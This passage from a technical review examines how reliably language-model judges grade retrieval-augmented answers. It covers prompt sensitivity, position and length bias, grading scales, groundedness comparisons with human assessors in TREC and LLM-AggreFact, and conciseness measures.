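Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But the 50-run verdict is the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

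### Changes to the wording and the model

Small edits to a judge's instructions can change its scores much more than rerunning it does. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* describes an attempt to improve the groundedness prompt in TruLens, the company's own tool, because the judge, GPT-4o, was passing too many unsupported statements. An automatic optimiser added two sentences, one telling the judge to consider indirect evidence and the other to reserve high scores for clear support. On about 11,000 test examples, unsupported statements that passed fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while supported statements that failed rose from 561 to 624. A developer who scored one system before this edit and another after it could easily have blamed the second system for lower scores caused by the stricter prompt.

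Prompt edits that keep the meaning can also change verdicts. Yagubyan gave both judges a second prompt with equivalent wording for ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Li, Dou and colleagues reversed the list of grade descriptions so that it ran from 5 down to 1, which changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's grades and 32% to 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They used temperature 0 but did not report how many grades changed when the prompt stayed the same, so some of the changes may be ordinary noise. GPT-4o's correlation with human grades rose slightly with the reversed list, so the changes did not consistently make the grades worse.

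Adding a reference answer scored 5 changed even more grades, between 35% and 49% across the five judges. But a reference answer gives the judge new information, and this one generally improved agreement with people. Reference answers scored 1 to 4 were riskier, because several judges tended to give the answer being judged the same score as the reference.

Replacing the judge with a newer version is a larger change. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with one objectively correct answer each. Kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. But it fell from 0.466 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.372 for GPT-5.4-mini, so an upgrade can make a judge worse, at least with reasoning switched off, as it was in this test.

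Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues warn about this but ran all their tests within five weeks, so they could not measure such drift. A developer can check for it by periodically regrading a fixed set of answers with the same prompt.

### Position bias with two answers and with one

Position bias originally meant a tendency to prefer the first of two answers, or the second. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The deviation was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased of these four, was also the most repeatable of the 16 models they tested for consistency, scoring 0.992 out of 1.

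Results on position bias in recent models conflict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found none in any of its judges from 2026. *BayesJudge* (2026) found little in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a great deal in Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of summaries. Swapping the order changed Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Norman and colleagues measured a deviation of only 0.041 for the same model on chatbot answers, so the bias seems to depend on the task and prompt as well as the model. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results.

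Even a judge that grades one answer at a time can show position bias, by favouring a grade because of its place in the list of options. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six open models graded single texts from 1 to 5 while the researchers rotated the list of grades. Each grade appeared equally often in each place, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each place 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, and GPT-OSS-120B chose each place about equally often.

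Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging ten rotated versions of the prompt improved agreement with people, while ten repeats of the same prompt at temperature 0 gave only 8% of that gain. For the judges that benefited from rotation, three different orders gave about two thirds of the gain.

When the judge graded several qualities in one prompt, their order also affected the grades. In the worst case, moving a quality within the list shifted its average grade by 0.80 on a five-point scale. CCRS uses a separate prompt for each quality, which avoids this problem, but LiteRAG gets three grades in one reply, so order could affect them. CCRS also describes only the two ends of its scale, so it has no full list of grades to reorder.

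### Choosing a scale

The example answer about EGFR contains three supported names and one unsupported name, epigen, which the model added from memory. With a yes/no grade for groundedness, the judge has to mark the whole answer good or bad. A middle grade can record partial support, but converting it to yes or no afterwards is risky. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the work of tool-using agents, converted grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 this way and counted every 0.5 as correct. This rewarded judges that often chose the middle grade, and the new ranking of judges had almost no correlation with the old one.

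Most of the evidence on longer scales comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models graded 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. The table gives the ICC between the average human grade and the average model grade, which here also falls if one side is consistently more generous:

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
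|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall, but only by a small margin. Each task had only 25 items, and raising Gemini's temperature from 0.7 to 1 on the 0 to 100 scale increased the ICC from 0.704 to 0.784, which is more than the whole difference between the scales in the bottom row. The task mattered far more than the scale, and the three tasks most like grading retrieval-augmented answers had the lowest agreement.

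A longer scale doesn't necessarily produce finer distinctions. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o choose from 99 grades instead of 9, the share of answer pairs with the same most probable grade rose from 17% to 20%. When they used the probability-weighted mean grade, rounded to the nearest step, ties fell from 16% to 3%. The extra steps therefore helped only when software could read the grade probabilities needed to calculate the mean.

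Xu and colleagues tested lists of two, three, five and nine grades. For five of their six judges, position bias was weakest with three or five grades. Three to five clearly described grades are therefore a sensible default, although the evidence against a 0 to 100 scale is weak.

### Single grades or a choice between two answers

Having a judge choose between two systems' answers can sometimes rank the systems in the same order as human experts when grading the answers separately does not. *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*, by Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues, compared two retrieval-augmented systems on 50 questions from a consulting company. Human experts gave the systems average grades of 3.5 and 4.5, while the judge, Prometheus 2, gave them 4.1 and 4.0. When choosing directly between the two answers, the experts preferred the second system 75% of the time and the judge 60%. Prometheus 2 was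 trained for grading, so the result may not carry over to zero-shot judges.

General models differ in whether they judge more accurately by choosing between answers or by grading each one separately. On one large test set, Wang and colleagues' best results for GPT-4o were 90.5% accuracy when it chose between answers and 88.0% when it graded them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate grades, at 79.3% against 74.2%.

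Forced choices can also exaggerate trivial differences. Yagubyan's judges often picked winners, though their average grades for the two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale. And a choice only shows which answer is better, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a live answer is good enough to show a user.

### Reasons before the grade

Asking a judge to explain itself before grading has mixed results. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a short explanation before the grade. When they used the mean of the probabilities, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 72.7% to 79.3% with separate grades, and GPT-4o from 87.4% to 88.0%. They attribute this to the judge committing to one line of argument, after which its probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty.

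When the software used only the top grade, as most software does, explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy slightly, from 84.0% to 85.1%. They also helped small models choose between two answers, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.6% to 74.2%. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved neither consistency nor agreement with human labels.

A reasoning model does this work at length before it replies. Xu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-OSS models. When the smaller model judged stories, its position bias fell sharply between low and medium effort but rose again at high effort. More effort did not reliably bring the grades closer to human ones. These are small open models, and the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 may behave differently.

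### Whether confidence predicts a correct grade

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the grades it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A developer could then accept the confident grades and have people check the rest.

Token probabilities carry some of this information. In Wang and colleagues' test, when GPT-4o's most probable grade was the same for two answers, the mean grade was higher for the better answer 72% of the time. On chatbot answers, using the mean instead of the most probable grade also reduced the squared error of the judge's preferences, which penalizes confident mistakes most, from 0.145 to 0.097. Squared error combines accuracy with calibration, so this drop doesn't show that a probability of 80% means an 80% chance of being right.

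Reasoning can make a model's rating probabilities uninformative. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models rated emotions in videos from 1 to 5. With thinking switched on, they put nearly all the probability on one rating for almost every video, so the probabilities no longer distinguished easy cases from hard ones.

Agreement between repeated runs is another possible sign of confidence, and requires no access to probabilities. A three-to-two split is a clear sign of uncertainty. Unanimous runs are weaker evidence that the score is right, because *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* found that its judges were stable whether they were right or wrong. None of these studies tested written statements of confidence from the judge. Before relying on any of these signals, a developer should check against a sample of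 human grades that the judge is right more often when the signal indicates higher confidence.

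## Groundedness: is the answer supported by the retrieved text?

People and models often disagree about groundedness, even though it seems like the easiest of the five qualities to grade. The judge only has to compare an answer with the retrieved text. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes, and some from how much text the judge compares at once.

### From one sentence to a long context

The smallest comparison is between one sentence of the answer and one passage. Suppose the passage lists EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin as molecules that bind to EGFR, and the answer contains the sentence "EGF and epigen bind to it." The judge first has to work out that "it" means EGFR and that the sentence makes two assertions, one for each molecule. It then has to find the lines relevant to each assertion and compare the details, including names, numbers, dates and how certain the wording is. The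 passage supports the assertion about EGF but doesn't mention epigen. Finally, the judge has to combine these two findings into one grade, such as "partial support".

Many sentences are unclear without their neighbours. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected test items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model read each statement alone. The model classed about 42% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation," which leaves the reader to guess what "this" is.

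One passage can also be too little evidence. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate this with an invented four-sentence policy. The first sentence limits a trial extension to the free plan, and the second limits it to new users who verify their identity. The third sets the trial at 14 days, and the fourth allows one extension of seven days. An assistant's answer makes five statements about it:

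| Statement in the answer | Evidence in the policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Second sentence | Contradicted |
| Users need no verification | Second sentence | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Third sentence | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend the free trial once, by 7 days | First, second and fourth sentences together | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | None | Not in the context |

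A judge given only two neighbouring sentences of the policy at a time would find no support for the statement about the extension, because no such pair contains all the conditions. A judge given the full text can combine the conditions, but it has more to search and may overlook a small contradiction.

When a judge grades a whole answer at once and fails it for any unsupported statement, long answers fail more often. A ten-sentence answer has about a 60% chance of passing if each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being grounded. If the judge instead gives an overall score, as in CCRS, one wrong dose in a page of accurate text may barely lower the score.

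Long contexts are hard for people too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark whose contexts average about 9,300 characters and reach 94,000. Even careful annotators can miss a subtle error when they have to find the evidence in that much text, so the benchmark has up to six annotations per sample. A plain prompted judge was competitive with the other detectors tested on TRIVIA+.

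### The TREC 2024 comparison

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of the smallest comparison, one sentence against one passage. It compared human assessors with GPT-4o on 45 submissions' answers to 36 topics. The topics were queries from Bing's search logs, such as one about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget did not allow people to check them all, so the assessors and GPT-4o judged each sentence against only the first passage it cited, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long.

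NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, trained the assessors, who made 10,907 judgments. They chose among three labels:

- **Full support:** the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of it.
- **No support:** the passage supports none of it.

GPT-4o was the zero-shot judge, with a single call per judgment. Its prompt described the same three labels, with instructions to check all the information in the sentence and return only the label. A sentence without a citation automatically counted as "no support".

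On 22 topics the assessors labelled the pairs from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of the 6,742 sentence–passage pairs. The table shows how the labels were distributed. Four of its cells (full–partial, full–none, partial–full and partial–none, with the human label first) were calculated from the published label totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
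| Human: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Human: partial | 9.9% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Human: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o gave a higher support label than the assessor on 31% of the pairs and a lower one on 13%. Where the assessor found no support, GPT-4o agreed on about 40% of the pairs and labeled 17% fully supported.

Thakur and colleagues don't report kappa for the full set, but their label counts are enough to calculate it. Chance agreement is about 34%, so kappa is about 0.33. That is low, but no second assessor labelled the whole set, so we don't know how much higher kappa between two people would have been.

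### Weighted precision and recall

To score a whole answer, Thakur and colleagues turn the labels into numbers: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. They then average them in two ways:

weighted precision = sum of the support values / number of judged citations

weighted recall = sum of the support values / number of sentences in the answer

In their example, an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partially supports it, the second cites a passage that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, because it also counts the uncited sentence.

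Precision is meant to penalise answers that cite too much. But the study judged only the first citation of each sentence, so irrelevant citations after it would not have lowered a system's score. For the same reason, a low score doesn't prove that an answer is ungrounded. The support may be in the second passage cited, or in a retrieved passage that the system failed to cite.

Although the human assessors and GPT-4o disagreed on individual pairs, they ranked the submissions similarly, with Kendall's tau above 0.79 for both measures. But GPT-4o gave higher scores, and its average support value across the from-scratch pairs works out to 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the assessors.

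### Who was right in the disputed cases

To test whether GPT-4o was too lenient, Thakur and colleagues sampled 15 disagreements per topic, 537 pairs in all, and had an independent assessor label them from scratch. On the topics where the original assessors had also worked from scratch, the independent assessor matched GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed pairs (kappa 0.29) and the original assessor on 31% (kappa −0.03). Both kappas are low partly because the sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed, so the independent assessor could not agree with both.

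This surprising result rests on one person's labels, and another assessor might have agreed with NIST's. It also covers only the disputes, about 44% of the from-scratch pairs. If the sample is representative, a 20-point advantage there comes to about 9 points across all pairs. Nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor agreed, and both could be wrong on some of those. The result is good evidence that many disagreements were not due to GPT-4o errors, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o is the better assessor.

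It also doesn't show that GPT-4o was right to use "partial support" so often. GPT-4o gave that label to about half of the disputed pairs, while the original assessors marked 47% of them "no support". The independent assessor was more generous than either, marking half of them "full support". Llama 3.1 405B, given the same prompt, agreed with GPT-4o much more than any person did, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch disputes. However, the two models may make the same mistakes.

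The middle label may cause disagreement because its boundary is vague. Nearly every sentence contains some detail, if only a name, that a passage on the same subject confirms. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" when the passage shared the sentence's theme but supported nothing in it. GPT-4o also treated related terms such as "police" and "security specialists" as equivalent, and sometimes missed unsupported information at the end of a sentence.

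The assessors' mistakes looked more like the result of tiredness. They overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Assessors also occasionally marked "full support" when the passage contained no evidence, perhaps because they already knew the fact.

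### What happens when assessors see the judge's label

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and the same calculation from the label counts gives a kappa of about 0.57.

Part of this rise is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen. An assessor who is unsure between "partial" and "none" can easily settle on the one already on the screen. But the label could also have helped, by sending a hurried assessor back to a line they had missed. The topics were also different, so some of the pairs may have been easier. GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly on both sets of topics, which makes a large difference in difficulty less likely but doesn't rule one out. A better test would show the label to some assessors and hide it from others on the same pairs, ideally with some deliberately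 wrong labels mixed in.

In a sample of cases where assessors saw GPT-4o's label and overruled it, an independent assessor agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the original assessor 37% of the time.

Showing human graders the judge's label may be a reasonable way to produce grades quickly, but it is a poor way to validate the judge, because the label then influences the human grades used to check it. A developer who wants to know how often a judge is right should hide its grades until the human ones are final.

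### The 2025 repeat

The following year's track replaced short queries with longer descriptions of what a user wanted to know. It also replaced GPT-4o as the judge with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-OSS 120B's support scores with those of NIST assessors on 17 of these descriptions, using the same three labels and two measures and again judging only the first citation.

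They report a high Kendall's tau for the ranking of submissions and call the model a reliable substitute for manual evaluation at that level. Their published scores show that the model scored almost every submission higher than the assessors did, with an average gap of about 13 points in weighted precision.

The gap varied between submissions, from almost nothing to 31 points. The assessors gave two submissions nearly the same weighted precision, 0.49, while the model gave one 0.80 and the other 0.57. A developer relying on the model's scores would have seen a large difference between two systems that the assessors rated almost equally. As in 2024, the scores don't show whether the model was too lenient or the assessors too strict, and this time no independent assessor reviewed the disagreements.

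### Current models on groundedness benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim, with 29,320 test claims in all. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A judge that passes everything therefore gets 50%. The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the 11 results. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on November 15, 2026 was 79.5%, from a model specialised in judging whether a document supports a claim.

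General models come close. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, an open model, at 77.6%. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a competing checker, gave an unnamed frontier model a single instruction and measured 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims. The average hides large differences between datasets, even among those that consist of answers to questions:

| Dataset | What the claims come from | Qwen3-32B | Unnamed frontier model |
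|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| RAGTruth | Retrieval-augmented answers and summaries | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 60.2% | 60.3% |

A developer can't assume that 80% on the benchmark means 80% on their own system's answers.

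The most recent result for a named frontier model is lower. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 73.8% (95% interval 68.8% to 78.8%) for GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. Raising the reasoning effort made no real difference (74.1%). But the prompt forbade reasoning in the reply, and even at high effort the model typically used only about 21 tokens of hidden reasoning per claim, so this is little evidence of how longer reasoning would affect accuracy.

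GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims as supported, and the reported figures imply that it rejected about 27% of the supported ones. The overall kappa works out at about 0.57. If 80 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, roughly the proportion in the RAGTruth part of the benchmark, a judge with these error rates would catch about 69 of the 80 and wrongly flag about 245 supported claims. Fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct, and it would rate 69% of the claims as grounded, when 92% were.

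This is the opposite of the TREC results, where GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B scored answers higher than people did. The models, instructions and human standards all differed between the studies. In their prompt, Do Rosario and Atef told the judge to reject a claim if any materially important part was missing or wrong, which would make it stricter. So developers can't apply one correction, such as subtracting ten points, to every groundedness judge.

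### Errors that judges miss

*FaithBench* (2024) is a deliberately hard test. It contains summaries by ten language models of 75 articles on which automatic detectors disagreed. Detectors were right only about half the time when it appeared. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) later tested zero-shot judges on FaithBench's clearer cases. The best, o3-mini at high reasoning effort, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, but only 63.3% with a different prompt. The same models did much better on ordinary material, with GPT-4o reaching 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries. These models are now well behind the frontier, so the FaithBench figures are a better guide to which cases are hard than to how a current judge would score.

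Tamber and colleagues then moved beyond zero-shot judging by giving o3-mini nine other human-annotated summaries of the same article, and its balanced accuracy rose to 84%. The examples show the judge what annotators count as an unwanted error, but they also show which facts in that article models tend to get wrong, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from a clearer definition of the task. Even with these examples, the judge passed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had marked as containing an unwanted error.

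A typical missed error is one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text. On AggreFact-CNN, a specialised checker that read each summary as a whole caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which uses several models and checks smaller pieces, caught 33. The additional errors it caught were mostly swapped sides and wrong times or quantities, and one was a writer whom the article never names. AI agents did this error analysis and no person checked it. The pattern does fit the earlier finding that judges often keep their verdict when someone deletes a hedge from a scientific claim, which also leaves nearly every word matching the source.

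### Errors in the human labels

On RAGTruth, a recent general model agrees with people fairly well. *TPA* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human verdict on 82% of 450 answers, with a kappa of 0.64. Annotators' mistakes probably explain some of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues describe a later project in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 RAGTruth answers, and the number of passages marked as unsupported rose from 86 to 865. The increase may partly reflect a stricter standard, but a judge that correctly flagged the additional passages would have scored lower under the original labels.

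GPT-6 Astra's results raise the same suspicion. It passed 28 claims that were labelled unsupported, and a specialised checker with a very different design also passed 24 of them. Either these claims contain errors that are hard for any model to detect, or some of them are supported.

To find labelling errors, Seo and colleagues ran four models on 1,749 balanced test items and picked out those where a model contradicted the human label and gave a convincing reason. Two people examined each of the 344 items that remained and judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous, together about 16% of the full set. After this review, the number of items labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN portion and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA portion, two of the datasets on which judges score worst.

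Judgments of the ambiguous items depend on how support is defined. In one item, the article called a football team "United" and the claim called it the "Red Devils", so a reader would accept the claim only if they knew that this is Manchester United's nickname. In others, the document left out part of a name, or the claim rounded 1,000.3 to 1,000. Two leading models at the time, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear items but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. Instructions on how to treat nicknames, rounding and common knowledge would settle many of these cases for both human graders and the judge.

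Cleaning the data raised the models' scores substantially. Zero-shot o1's macro F1, which like balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Label errors could therefore explain why scores on LLM-AggreFact have clustered just below 80% while models have improved elsewhere. But the cleaning favoured the models, because people re-examined a label only when at least one model's answer differed from it. Wrong labels that matched all four models' answers stayed in the data, so those answers still count as correct. The true accuracy of a good zero-shot judge on clear cases is probably between its scores on the original benchmarks and its score on the cleaned one.

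## Relevance, density and the effect of length

A fully grounded answer can still miss the point of the question or contain too much padding. A judge's relevance grade should catch the first fault, and its density grade the second. Researchers have collected very few human grades for either quality, and an answer's length can distort both grades.

### Grading relevance directly

To grade relevance, the judge identifies what kind of answer the question calls for, including any conditions such as a date or a group of people. It then checks whether the answer provides that. The truth of the answer should not affect the grade.

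Suppose a user asks which molecules block EGFR, and the system replies, "EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin bind to EGFR." These three molecules activate EGFR, so the reply answers a different question. To mark it down, the judge has to distinguish "bind to" from "block", even though the reply is fluent, names the right receptor and lists molecules.

Judges often wrongly prefer answers of this general kind. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially appealing features. With a plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 66.5% for Llama 3.3 70B to 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures are only a rough guide, because the experiments date from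 spring 2025 and LLMBar does not isolate relevance from other qualities.

Direct evidence on retrieval-augmented answers is scarce. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested the relevance of the retrieved context instead, because human-annotated data on answer relevance was "not readily available". *ragR* (2026), which presents an evaluation package for the R programming language, uses 90 answers that two annotators rated as fully, partially or not relevant. However, the package used GPT-4o-mini with the RAGAS method, which scores relevance by generating questions from the answer, so the study did not test direct grading.

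| Source document | Annotators matched each other | Package matched annotators | Weighted kappa, package and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Policy brief on social media | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 97% | 82% | −0.07 |

The annotators rated every answer in the first two sets fully relevant, so those sets can't show whether the package would detect an irrelevant answer. *ragR* describes the agreement as strong, using a statistic that stays close to the raw percentage agreement when one grade dominates. But on the *Alice* questions, where the annotators marked a few answers down, the package marked down different ones.

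People do not always agree this well about relevance. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) used ten annotators but kept the relevance ratings of only seven after comparing their kappa scores.

Asking the judge to choose the more relevant of two answers brings back position bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, this bias was stronger for relevance than for naturalness, truthfulness, safety or overall quality. When judges saw the same two answers in both orders, they chose whichever came first both times in 17.9% of the relevance comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 2.9%.

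A random sample of a system's answers is a poor test of a relevance judge because most of them will probably be relevant, judging by the many full marks in CCRS. A developer can add harder cases by pairing questions with good answers to similar questions and having people confirm that the answers don't address their new questions. The developer can then count how many of these answers the judge still marks as relevant.

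### Passage relevance is a separate quality

Passage relevance measures whether a retrieved passage is useful for the question, before the system writes an answer. A system can retrieve relevant passages and still write an answer that strays from the question, or retrieve nothing useful and still answer well from what its model learned in training.

The TREC 2025 track tested automatic labels for passage relevance. Upadhyay and colleagues describe how the organisers divided each long request into subtopics. For example, a request about the impact of sport on society included athletes' pay, inclusion and business influence. NIST's assessors then labelled passages by how many subtopics they covered:

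| Label | What the passage contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to the request |
| 1 | Related but general information |
| 2 | An answer to one subtopic |
| 3 | Answers to two or three subtopics |
| 4 | Answers to four or more subtopics |

The best submissions matched the assessors' labels on only 30% to 34% of the passages. The highest kappa was 0.21, for GPT-OSS 120B at medium reasoning effort, and the same setup at high effort reached only 0.12. Another submission matched 32% of the labels with a kappa of 0.00.

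Exact agreement on five levels is a strict test because confusing 2 with 3 counts as much as confusing 0 with 4. The model and the assessors may also have had different instructions. The organisers' published prompt includes a rule to lower the label by one or two levels if the passage contains irrelevant material, but their description of the assessors' scale does not. A model that followed this rule could disagree with the assessors even after reading the passage correctly.

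Labels from an ensemble of models nevertheless ranked the 46 retrieval submissions much as the assessors' labels did. On a standard measure of the top 30 results, the same two systems came first and second with both sets of labels. These figures don't measure answer relevance, which involves a different text and usually a simpler scale.

### Judged density and counted density

CCRS asks its judge for a single density grade that balances brevity against content. Software can also calculate density by counting. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this formula:

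information density = number of atomic facts in the answer / length of the answer

An atomic fact is a single piece of information that can be checked on its own. Another option is to count only key facts, the ones a good answer needs, and divide that count by the number of separate statements in the answer.

The two formulas treat padding differently. Take three answers to the original question about which molecules interact with EGFR:

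- **Short:** "EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin bind to EGFR."
- **Padded:** "Several molecules are known to bind to EGFR. One of these molecules is EGF. Another molecule that binds to EGFR is TGF-alpha. A third such molecule is amphiregulin."
- **With background:** the short answer, followed by "EGFR is a receptor on the cell surface."

| Answer | Words | Distinct facts | Key facts | Statements | Facts per 100 words | Key facts per statement |
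|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 43 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 28 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 0.75 |
| With background | 15 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 27 | 0.75 |

The padded answer states the same facts as the short one in four times as many words, so its facts per word fall by three quarters. Its key facts per statement fall by only a quarter, because this formula doesn't account for wordiness within a statement, and the only padding it counts is the empty opening statement. The formula also scores padding the same as true background information, which some readers might want.

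The score depends on how the software splits the text into statements. In the table, the short answer has three statements, one for each molecule. If each sentence counted as one statement, the short answer would score 3 instead of 1.

Neither formula penalises omissions. The one-word answer "EGF" has the highest density, one fact per word, but leaves out six of the seven molecules. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore report recall alongside density.

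### Human checks on conciseness grades

A judge could in principle handle these cases better than a formula by deciding whether the background is useful or whether a short answer leaves out too much, but there is little evidence that judges do this well. In the closest test, *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) examined conciseness, the brevity half of density. They had GPT-4o pad answers to questions about Wikipedia pages without adding facts. Three people then rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5 and chose the more concise answer in each pair.

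When a language model scored answers for conciseness from 0 to 10, its scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.108 with the human ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. When it chose between two answers, it matched the human choice only 39% of the time.

Ghafari and colleagues' own method did much better. It has a model write two summaries of the answer and a third version with all unnecessary words removed, then measures how much shorter these versions are, since a concise answer shrinks less. Depending on the model, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.47 to 0.63 and matched the human choice in 90% to 94% of pairs.

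Judging by the reported p-values, the test used only about 40 to 50 answers. The scoring prompt also left out the question, so the model couldn't tell which details the user needed. The 39% is suspiciously low, because counting words would probably have solved the task if each pair matched an original answer with its padded version, as the design suggests. A fault in the prompt or the processing of replies may explain part of the failure, so the result does not prove that current models can't judge conciseness.

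Density grades from a model judge lack good support. Until someone compares them with human grades on a larger set of retrieval-augmented answers, developers are better off reporting length and recall separately. If they need a density grade, they should check it on answers that contain the same facts but differ in length.

### Measuring verbosity bias

A judge that usually picks the longer answer is not necessarily biased, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the effect of length from that of content.

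One way to measure a judge's length bias is to compare its preferences with people's. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 9.9 points more often. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini preferred it about 2 points less often. When people rated two answers as equally good but a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

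Another measure, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies to judges of image-based answers, compares accuracy on two groups of pairs:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

A judge that is right on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second has a bias of +20 points. A negative bias means the judge favours short answers.

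The most direct way to test the effect of length is to change it while keeping the facts fixed. Soumik did this with 50 pairs, each containing an original answer and an expanded version. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, with instructions to add detail but no new facts. A second set of 25 pairs each contained a full answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, so that in these the longer answer was better.

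| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer when the facts are the same | Chose the full answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
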